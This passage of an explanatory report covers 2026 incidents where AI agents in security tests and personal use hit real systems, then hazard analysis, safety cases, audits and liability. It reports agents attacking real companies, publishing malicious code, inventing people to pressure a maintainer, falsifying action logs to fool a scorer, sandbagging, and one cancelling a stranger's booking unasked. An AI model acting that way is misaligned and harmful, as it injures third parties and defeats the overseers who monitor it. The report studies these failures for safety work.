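OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs.

The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that the models had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic had also left off the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its products, although the models still had their safety training.

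Three models behaved in three different ways:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks said it was 2026.
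- An internal research model, the newest, broke into a company's application after failing to reach its fictional target. It later realised that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

The public registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. The newest model stopped itself, and Anthropic mentions no safeguard that stopped Opus 4.7. Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, and the earliest dates from April, so they went undetected for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

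Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of alignment. This is reasonable for the first contact with each real system, because a security tester who has been told that a network is fake will attack whatever is on it, and the false information came from the people running the test. The argument is much weaker for what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised that its target was real, because its training should then have led it to stop. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

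The contrast between the oldest and newest models suggests that better training can help when a barrier has failed. But the evidence is thin, as Anthropic acknowledges, because this was not a controlled comparison. The newest model stopped in a single run, and only after it had broken in. It had also found a machine with no connection to the exercise, whereas Opus 4.7 was attacking a company with the same name as its assigned target, which gave it an excuse to continue. A fair comparison would put both models in both situations many times.

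In the experiments on covert actions, models behaved better when they believed they were being tested, but here Claude models behaved worse because they thought nothing was real. Training a model to be relaxed in simulations is therefore risky if the model cannot reliably tell when it is in one.

### The AI Security Institute's runs on the live internet

UK AISI also had an incident in the same month. It had set agents from seven models to solve security challenges on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It did not tell the agents to avoid real targets, leaving out this safeguard because it had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

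In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

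The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, before starting a full investigation. OpenAI's staff had also looked into their alert on 27 June, but let the test continue. AISI caught the activity in three days, much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic did, although it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

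AISI's figures also allow a rough comparison between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

All the models had internet access, but nearly all the trouble came from one of them. This suggests that the model's own properties matter a great deal once a barrier is missing. However, the nine runs were not independent. An agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the difference may also reflect ability, since a weaker model might not have thought of these methods or been able to carry them out. (The ranking of models can also change with the task, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and Sol.)

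In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But AISI found that agents sometimes went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so correcting the instructions would not have prevented every case.

### A stranger's place in a gym class

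The gym incident is the least serious of the four and the only one from ordinary use. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), an Australian man asked his personal AI agent to book a fitness class that had sold out. The agent found a flaw in the gym's website and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. It used OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model (Willison, 2026).

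The man later asked whether the agent could move him up from fourth place on a waiting list. The agent found that the booking software did not check whether a user was allowed to cancel someone else's reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the first person on the list, which moved the man up to third place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the agent's message reporting the result. The man asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

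The incident was detected almost immediately because the agent reported what it had done. The agent showed no sign of the deception seen in the other incidents. But its report came too late to help the stranger, and the man could not have stopped the cancellation because the agent didn't ask him first.

The failure was in software that a gym had bought or rented, not in a safeguard belonging to Anthropic or the user. The software did not check whether customers had permission to cancel other people's bookings. Customers had presumably never found this gap because the website gave them no button for doing so. The agent could send requests directly to the underlying software, and it tried things that a person in a hurry to book a class would not.

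### How Lu and Bengio classify the failures

In their September 2026 paper, Lu and Bengio sort the failures in these four cases into ten kinds and assign each kind to the model, the system or both. The assignment shows where a failure mainly occurred, which is not necessarily its only cause.

| Level | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reaching a goal by an unintended route; deception | The gym agent improved its user's position by cancelling another person's reservation |
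| Model and system | Uncontrolled coordination; acting on unclear authorisation; failing to stop or ask | Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was probably real |
| System | Ineffective isolation; excessive access; weak authentication; weak permission checks; inadequate monitoring | Anthropic's test machines had internet access that nobody intended |

Five of the ten kinds are purely system-level and two are purely model-level. This is weak evidence that systems cause more of the harm, because the count depends on how finely the categories are divided. For example, Lu and Bengio list weak authentication separately from weak permission checks, but put both cheating on a test and removing a stranger from a queue under specification gaming. If they had divided model failures as finely, the totals might have been equal.

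The three mixed categories are more informative. One of them is the failure to stop. A model can stop because it recognises that something is wrong, or the harness can stop it by requiring approval before the next action. Opus 4.7 did not stop itself, and the test had no control that would have stopped it. Either fix would have limited the damage. The classification records this joint failure accurately, but it does not show which fix would have been more reliable or who could have made it.

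### Would a better model or a better barrier have been enough?

In the gym case, either a system-level or a model-level safeguard would have been enough. A permission check in the booking software would have protected the stranger from any agent, and from any dishonest customer who found the gap. So would a model that asked before testing the flaw on a real person. The safeguards differ in who could have provided them. Anthropic can improve its model, but it cannot repair every gym's website, and the gym may not have known that AI agents were using its software. The user could have set OpenClaw to ask before making changes, if he had expected this kind of problem.

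In the Anthropic case, disconnecting the machines from the internet would have prevented all three incidents with little disruption, since the exercises were not supposed to use it. Anthropic thinks that a simple instruction about which systems were in scope might also have worked. A better model would have been a less reliable solution, because it would have had to work out from small clues that its instructions were false before it broke in.

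AISI's agents needed internet access to download tools, but AISI could have blocked them from creating accounts or sending messages, which would have stopped the worst behaviour. A better model might also have been enough to prevent it, since nothing in the agent's instructions required it to deceive real people, and the other models mostly didn't.

The OpenAI case is the hardest because the company already had barriers, and its agents got through them by finding flaws that nobody knew about. When OpenAI blocked the known flaws, the agents found another route within two days, so better patching would probably have failed too. This is the best real-world support so far for the argument that a capable model can defeat the barriers around it.

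Other system-level measures could still have worked. Removing Artifactory would have closed the route the agents used, and OpenAI later removed it from that research environment. The agents used Artifactory to reach the internet, communicate and store their tools, so compromising this one service undermined both the network limits and the separation between agents. If the staff on call had ended the test on 27 June, the Hugging Face attack in July would probably not have happened.

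A better model would have been enough only if it behaved well almost every time. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents and each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would. In the actual incident, one agent's discovery also drew in hundreds of others. A model that rarely starts an attack but usually joins one would look safe when researchers test one agent at a time.

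OpenAI's follow-up tests give some idea of how much ordinary safeguards would have helped. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the harness and system instructions from its coding product, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers and already knew which behaviour to look for.

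The result also shows how much the two levels depend on each other. New instructions only work if the model has learned to follow them. If many agents followed them and a few did not, those few could still try to break through the sandbox, and OpenAI would need the sandbox to stop them.

In hindsight, an identifiable barrier would have prevented each of these incidents, and the same is true of most accidents in older industries. This makes barriers look more dependable than they are, because nobody knew in advance which one would matter. A developer running a test can inspect its own network, but it has no such control over other people's websites. When an agent acts on those sites, much more depends on whether the model exploits the security weaknesses it finds.

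### Why the incidents give no rate

Anthropic found serious behaviour in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, although both sets of tests included Mythos 5, because the test conditions differed. AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic does not say how many of its runs combined an open connection with a real target that the model might mistake for part of the exercise. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent would misbehave in a shop or an office.

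In three of the cases, the agents were also taking security tests, in which a model's task is to break into systems, and the evaluators had deliberately removed safeguards. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. That may be true for cyberattacks, which its classifiers are designed to detect, but the gym agent ran on a commercially available model and no safeguard prevented it from cancelling the booking. A classifier trained on serious attacks may not flag a single cancelled reservation.

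The incidents are not a random sample either. Anthropic looked through its old tests because OpenAI had disclosed a problem. Other developers may have had similar incidents that they did not find or did not publish. The number of known incidents therefore partly depends on how hard each organisation looked. The gym case is public because its user talked about it, and there is no way to tell how many other personal agents have done something similar.

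Most of the available information also comes from the organisations involved. METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI was more independent, and they took no payment, but OpenAI chose the date range their questions covered and could remove non-public information. The three investigators worked on site for six days, relied heavily on AI agents to read the huge number of records, and could not question the main model. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training. They also admit that they considered whether a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, though they stand by their conclusions.

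According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. It accepts that this could take weeks or months. Without such investigations, the public has only OpenAI's own account of the link between its training rewards and the attack.

### What the organisations changed

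The quickest responses were to halt evaluations and work on models. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had shut down almost all work involving the model family that led the attack, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and the models derived from it. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Bloomberg reported that later in the year OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems until it had cut off their internet access.

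A pause is an organisational safeguard. It removes the immediate danger without requiring a diagnosis, which is useful when nobody yet knows whether the model or its surroundings contributed more to the problem. But it improves neither, so its value depends on what the developer does before restarting.

OpenAI's longer-term changes cover every layer it controls. In the harness, it now requires risky code to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate sets of network controls, so an agent that defeats one still faces the other. In training, it is adding examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties, penalising misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene. It is also deciding in advance who has the authority to stop a test. This last change takes little effort and addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly.

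It is too early to say whether the new training works. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September, still tended to exceed its authority, but its training may have begun before many of the changes were made. Network controls are easier to assess, because an engineer can check whether a connection is closed.

Anthropic plans to monitor its tests more closely, check outside partners more strictly, and do more to train its models not to go to the lengths that Mythos 5 did. AISI is limiting internet access in its simulated networks, adding live monitoring, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. AISI does not train the models, so all its remedies are at the system level, as they would be for most companies that deploy an agent. Its new principle is that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Neither Anthropic nor the developer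 of the gym's booking software responded to Engadget's questions about that incident.

OpenAI has placed particular hope in monitoring its models' chains of thought, and aims to do so whenever a model is connected to tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing what had happened.

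The same incident shows a weakness in this approach. Many agents tried to tamper with the record of their actions to fool the scorer, and about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined managed to falsify parts of it. The agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not read it. Lu and Bengio recommend monitors that receive copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel, so that the agent cannot alter the records or detect that anyone is watching. This would protect the record of the agent's actions but would not ensure that its written reasoning is honest. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, which gives the models less reason to hide anything there. However, it has now said publicly that it reads these chains of thought, and future models may learn this from their training data.

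## Hazard analyses and safety cases for AI

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI closed gaps that agents had already found. In a hazard analysis, engineers work through the system on paper to look for such gaps before an accident. In a safety case, they set out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Both methods come from older hazardous industries, and AI developers have started to adopt parts of them.

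In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) notes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way of identifying hazards. A workshop can produce good ideas, but nobody can tell afterwards what the participants missed.

### STPA on the refund agent

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Leveson's theory that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst treats a system as a set of controllers, which can be people, teams, programs or AI models. Each controller gives commands and receives feedback, and the analyst looks for commands that could be unsafe.

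The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid. For the retailer and its customers, these might be refunds to people who are not owed them, private data disclosed to strangers, and customers never getting their money back. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses. One hazard is that the agent pays refunds that customers are not owed. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must not pay a refund unless the customer is owed one.

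The second step is to draw the control structure. The retailer's management sets the refund policy and the $50 limit, and receives monthly figures on losses and complaints. Staff write the system instructions and approve refunds above $50. The model sends a payment request to the harness, which orders the payment from the bank. The bank's confirmation goes into the payments database, which the model can read. The customer's email is meant only as information about a claim, but the model receives it as text, just as it receives the retailer's instructions, so the analyst should add an unintended line of control from the customer to the model.

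In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent issues no refund for a kettle that never arrived | The customer's money |
| Someone gives it when they should not | The agent issues a refund because a line in an incoming email tells it to | The retailer's money |
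| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent issues a second refund while the first is still on its way | The retailer's money |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The harness keeps one customer's records open while the agent answers the next email | The first customer's privacy |

The analyst ignores existing safeguards at this stage, and looks for causes in the fourth step. The second refund in the table could happen if a refund takes five days to arrive and the database lists it only after the bank confirms it. On the third day, the customer writes truthfully that she has received nothing. The model checks the database, as its instructions require, finds no refund and pays again. The model, the harness and the database have all worked as designed. A test of the model would count this decision as correct, because the model acted properly on the information it had.

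There may also be causes higher up in the organization. If management sees only monthly totals, for example, nobody will notice that some customers are receiving two refunds.

The analyst can now write a requirement specifically for the harness, which must record every refund it orders and refuse a second refund for the same order unless an employee approves it. The retailer can check this with ordinary software tests. The rule would also stop the dishonest claim for the $45 kettle, which the $50 limit let through.

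The refund issued in response to instructions in an email has a different cause. The model cannot reliably distinguish the retailer's instructions from the customer's text. Better training would help, but nobody could verify a requirement that the model never be fooled. The retailer could instead require the harness to release money only if the order record shows a return or a failed delivery, whatever reason the model gives.

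*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out that engineers can trace each requirement back to a hazard and a loss. If a manager later wants to remove the rule about second refunds to speed up the service, she can look up why it is there.

### Starting from component faults

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with the parts of a system and work out how each could fail and what effect the failure would have. One entry for the refund agent might be that the model obeys an instruction in white text, because its training included too few examples of such instructions, and sends ten customers' addresses to a stranger.

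Touzet and colleagues describe an extended version in which engineers also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The engineers usually multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Suppose the retailer uses scales from 1 to 10. Leaked addresses might score 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, and a double refund 3 × 6 × 3 = 54. The totals are equal even though a double refund is a nuisance to the retailer and leaked addresses could put a customer in danger.

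Khlaaf objects to using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on AI. The method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random, for instance because of radiation, at rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that can only be removed by changing the design. Measuring a random failure rate therefore does little to reveal the design problem. Models add a further difficulty because their designers decide how they learn but not what they learn. FMEA also focuses on individual parts, so it can miss failures that emerge from the whole system.

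Khlaaf's objection is convincing about the numbers in an FMEA, but less so about the list of failures. An engineer can record that a model might obey a hidden instruction without claiming to know how often it will. Touzet and colleagues, for example, list a model that only appears aligned as a failure, and training that rewards it for tricking human reviewers as the cause. But engineers using FMEA would catch the double refund only if they thought to list the database's five-day delay as a fault, even though the database was working as designed.

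### Defining the operating conditions

Khlaaf suggests that assessors describe an AI system's operating conditions under five headings:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including those who use the system and those whose data it contains
- the route by which harm could arise, such as training data, the model or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
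- the assets at stake, such as money or data

The assessors consider how the headings interact and record the hazards they find. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training data represented those patients poorly. In another, a calculation in a self-driving car produces an invalid number, which reaches the speed limit setting and causes uncontrolled acceleration. In a third, labelling hateful text distresses workers, which can happen even if the finished model works perfectly.

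The retailer could use the heading on protected characteristics to consider whether its agent distrusts claims in imperfect English. A test that only counts the false claims the agent catches would not reveal this, and the agent might even score better by refusing more of these customers.

### Trials of STPA on AI systems

According to Mylius, case studies by Rismani and colleagues (2024) showed how unsafe commands can lead to losses in narrow AI systems. His study extends the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. It examines an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code.

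Mylius listed 14 entities, including staff, software and several AI models, along with six possible losses. He then concentrated on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards. From the many unsafe commands he found, he chose four and worked out how each could come about:

- Staff detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down, because the company wants the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
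- The agent persuades a human reviewer that malicious code is harmless, because it can communicate with the reviewer and nobody checks the reviewer's decisions.
- A command to erase the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nothing confirms whether the erasure worked.
- The agent hides notes in ordinary files, so it can remember its plans after its memory has been erased.

Testing the model alone would not show that the security team lacks authority. Two of the scenarios also partly resemble what happened at OpenAI the following year, when staff let a security test continue after an alert and agents used a software service to store tools and leave messages. But OpenAI's staff seem to have misjudged how serious the alert was, whereas Mylius imagined staff giving in to commercial pressure. A method that produces many scenarios will also get some right by chance.

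Mylius compared his results with an earlier sketch of a safety case for the same scenario, which was not meant to be exhaustive. He did not compare STPA with model tests or another hazard analysis method, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The study is therefore good evidence that STPA can uncover human and organisational causes, but it does not show that STPA finds more than FMEA or a well-run workshop would.

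*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses language models to help with hazard analysis. The hazards include a call to the model that the software never logs, results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. These are faults in the software around the model, so installing a better model would not remove them.

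The main obstacle to wider use of STPA seems to be the labour it requires. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats this, rather than the method's value, as the binding constraint. Mylius acknowledges that developers under pressure may find STPA too slow, but cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. They estimated that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

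That is a good result for two people's work, though the estimate was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of online services. Five months is roughly twice the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a new model could be released before an analysis is finished. However, much of an analysis can be reused. If the retailer switches to a new model, for example, its bank will still take five days to confirm a refund. Language models can also speed up the work by drafting the lists of unsafe commands and causes, provided that someone has dealt with the hazards of using them this way.

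### How a safety case works

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each one with evidence. The retailer might claim that its agent will lose less than $2,000 a month to wrongful refunds. To support this, it would have to show that:

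- it has looked systematically for ways the agent could pay wrongly, with the hazard analysis as evidence
- a safeguard covers each important hazard, such as the rule on second refunds
- the safeguards work, according to software tests and a trial with realistic claims
- staff will notice if conditions change, for instance because monitoring reports repeated refunds every day

For a more dangerous system, the developer might argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that barriers around it would prevent the harm, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it.

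Arguments that a system is unable to cause a harm can be very strong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This is more convincing than any calculation that an explosion is unlikely. AI developers rarely have such a firm basis. They usually infer a model's inability from tests, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately do badly in tests without being noticed. Arguments from inability will also apply to fewer harms as models become more capable.

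A developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause harm has to argue that barriers would prevent the harm or that the model is trustworthy. The evidence for barriers includes attempts to escape from a sandbox or get past a classifier, but testers may miss a flaw that an agent later finds. The evidence for trustworthiness comes mainly from the model's behaviour, which may differ when the model recognises a test. Using both arguments is safer, as long as the safety case does not assume that barriers and trustworthiness fail independently. The retailer can't argue that its agent is unable to pay refunds, because paying them is the agent's job, so the retailer's safety case has to rely mostly on the harness.

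*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "developers" to mean the companies that make frontier systems, not those that build products with them. The proposal therefore would not cover the retailer, even though only the retailer knows about the delay in its payments database.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

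On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is less demanding than a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company says each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

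It makes sense to require a safety case for training as well as for release. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so a safety case required only before release would have come too late.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and it thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on alignment and system-level controls. The model's trustworthiness therefore matters more as restrictions on it are loosened, and it is one of the hardest things to establish by testing.

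In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be "miles ahead" of current practice. That seems fair, though the reviews take place inside OpenAI, which loses money when a release is late. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both are closer to the company than an outside regulator would be.

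### How a safety case can mislead

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they think AI developers use them with too little scepticism. They warn that AI assurance can address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques, or leave the public without an explanation of its claims.

They argue that the focus on catastrophic misuse has drawn attention away from everyday harms, which may become intolerable when millions of people experience them. They also report that accidents with modern aircraft have all come from safety requirements that failed to deal with a hazard, and none from a failure to check that a system met its requirements. This is a strong argument for spending more on hazard analysis, especially at the companies that build products with a model.

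Bloomfield and Rushby think red teaming and similar tests provide very little confidence in critical systems, because developers lack a theory that connects the test results to what they want to know. For example, Anthropic found that one group of red teamers could not produce a universal jailbreak for its production classifiers, but a safety case would need a claim about what a different group of attackers will achieve next year.

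People who write a safety case also tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want them to include doubts, called defeaters, in the argument, and to either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The retailer's case might include the defeater that the payments database may be out of date. If nobody could refute it, the retailer would have to fix the problem or accept some double refunds. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend commissioning counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe.

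### Estimating how often harm occurs

Neither a hazard analysis nor a safety case measures how often harm occurs. STPA can show that the refund agent may pay twice, but not whether this happens once a year or ten times a day. Khlaaf's method calls for an estimate of each hazard's likelihood, but she leaves how to make that estimate to later research.

Touzet and colleagues say that safety cases do not aim to estimate the likelihood and severity of risks, and that capability test scores are only an input to such estimates. They want developers to describe each path from hazard to harm and then estimate the probability of every step. The retailer could do this from its own records. If it issues 10,000 refunds a month, 2% of customers write again before the money arrives, and the agent pays 90% of them a second time, the agent will make 180 double refunds a month. At an average of $30 each,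 these would cost $5,400, so the retailer could not justify a claim that its monthly losses will stay below $2,000.

Nobody has such records for a rare catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues suggest asking trained experts for estimates and using simulations to show the range of possible outcomes. This shows the uncertainty but can't replace the missing data. A long list of hazards is therefore not evidence that a system is dangerous, and analysts may have a short list only because they stopped early.

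### Auditing the whole company

Someone outside the company also needs to check its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts do this with secure access to confidential information. Most outside evaluators now have only the same access as ordinary users, and they focus on models, paying less attention to safety culture or how a company manages risk. Their assessments also usually cover a single point in time, although companies often change their systems afterwards.

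Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor could be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole:

- The auditor examines the main product and misses a riskier system, such as the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.
- The company changes a setting after the audit, perhaps by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- The auditor assumes that safe components make a safe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when software connects it to many tools. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe.
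- The auditor checks the public service but not the computers that store the weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

Their auditors would therefore examine three areas: models and the systems around them, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware records could reveal a large training run that the company had not announced. Interviews with staff could show who has the authority to stop a test, or whether the company has a culture of cutting corners. Such an audit might have revealed that OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the agents' message board.

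Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors would get more confidential information and depend less on the company's own statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. At every level, auditors should state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions should expire when those conditions change.

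Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from a larger market for audits. They acknowledge that auditors may also rely on money and access from the companies they audit. They recommend disclosing financial ties, exploring other ways to pay auditors, and creating a non-profit body that would have its standards approved by government and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027. Its standards will be more credible if the companies cannot veto them.

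Even a level 4 audit of the company that developed the retailer's model would not cover the retailer's payments database, so the retailer would still have to find out for itself that its agent can pay the same refund twice.

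## How law divides responsibility between developers and deployers

The hazard analysis showed that the retailer could prevent double refunds with a simple software rule. The law determines whether the retailer has to prevent them, and who pays if it doesn't. Regulation sets duties that a company must meet in advance, such as testing a product or reporting incidents. Liability determines who compensates the victim after harm occurs, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent it.

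### Nuclear operators and airlines

Under the main treaties on nuclear liability, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, only the operator of a plant is liable for nuclear damage from an accident there. Victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless. Even if a defective valve caused the accident, they cannot sue its manufacturer, and the operator can usually recover money from the manufacturer only if their contract allows it. In return, countries can limit how much the operator pays, and the operator must carry insurance or other financial security.

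Under this arrangement, victims don't have to find out which of hundreds of suppliers was at fault. Only the operator needs insurance for a major accident, so insurers can put their limited capacity behind one policy. Suppliers wanted the protection because a single accident could have ruined a pump maker. When India passed a law in 2010 that let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there.

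The United States limits nuclear liability through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar scheme for AI, in which developers that obtain a safety certificate would have their liability capped. The paper acknowledges that a cap on payments does not limit the harm itself. A cap also weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because a developer that could cause $100 billion of damage but would never pay more than $10 billion has a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the damage.

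It is also unclear who the "operator" of an AI system would be. A nuclear plant has one licensed operator at a known site. The refund agent's model runs on the developer's computers, but the retailer runs the agent, and thousands of other businesses may use the same model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful in itself. The lesson here is that making one party liable works best when it is obvious who that party is.

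Aviation law divides duties among several parties. The manufacturer must show that its design meets airworthiness standards and must report serious defects found later. The airline is responsible for keeping each aircraft airworthy, even if it pays another firm to do the maintenance, and that firm must follow approved procedures. The regulator certifies all of them and can order repairs to every aircraft of a type. The law divides duties this way because no single company has all the necessary information. For example, an airline cannot easily check the assumptions behind flight-control software, as the 737 MAX showed, and a manufacturer cannot see whether a mechanic has fitted an O-ring.

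Passengers' families can receive money without first sorting out these duties. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which covers most international flights, the airline must pay proven damages of up to about $200,000 for each passenger killed or injured in an accident, whoever was at fault. It must also pay any damages above that amount unless it can show that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The airline can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or the maintenance firm.

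### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed as a general principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This is not always the party whose component failed.

American courts consider a related question when they decide whether someone was negligent. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not have one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed this reasoning as a formula. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

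B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. The formula shows whether a precaution was worth taking, while Calabresi's principle shows who should take it.

The retailer is better placed than the model's developer to prevent double refunds. These refunds cost $5,400 a month in the earlier example, so if an engineer can add the missing rule for $3,000, the rule pays for itself in under a month. The developer couldn't write this rule because it doesn't know that the retailer's database is five days behind.

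Instructions hidden in emails threaten every business that uses the model. Suppose 10,000 businesses could each buy a filter for $200 a year, or $2 million a year in total, and the developer could achieve the same protection through extra training for $500,000. In that case, the developer should do the training. But if training stops most attacks and not all of them, the cheapest solution might be for the developer to train the model and for each business to restrict what its agent can access.

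The principle also assumes that the cheapest preventer knows about the danger, which the gym with the faulty booking software may not have done.

### The EU's duties for developers of models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates models and systems separately. It calls a company a provider if it develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer if it uses a system in its work. The same company can be both.

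The first set of duties applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as the one the refund agent uses. European Commission guidance covers models that can generate language and whose training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 53*, its online text of the relevant part of the Act, requires providers to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results
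- give information to companies that want to build the model into their systems
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
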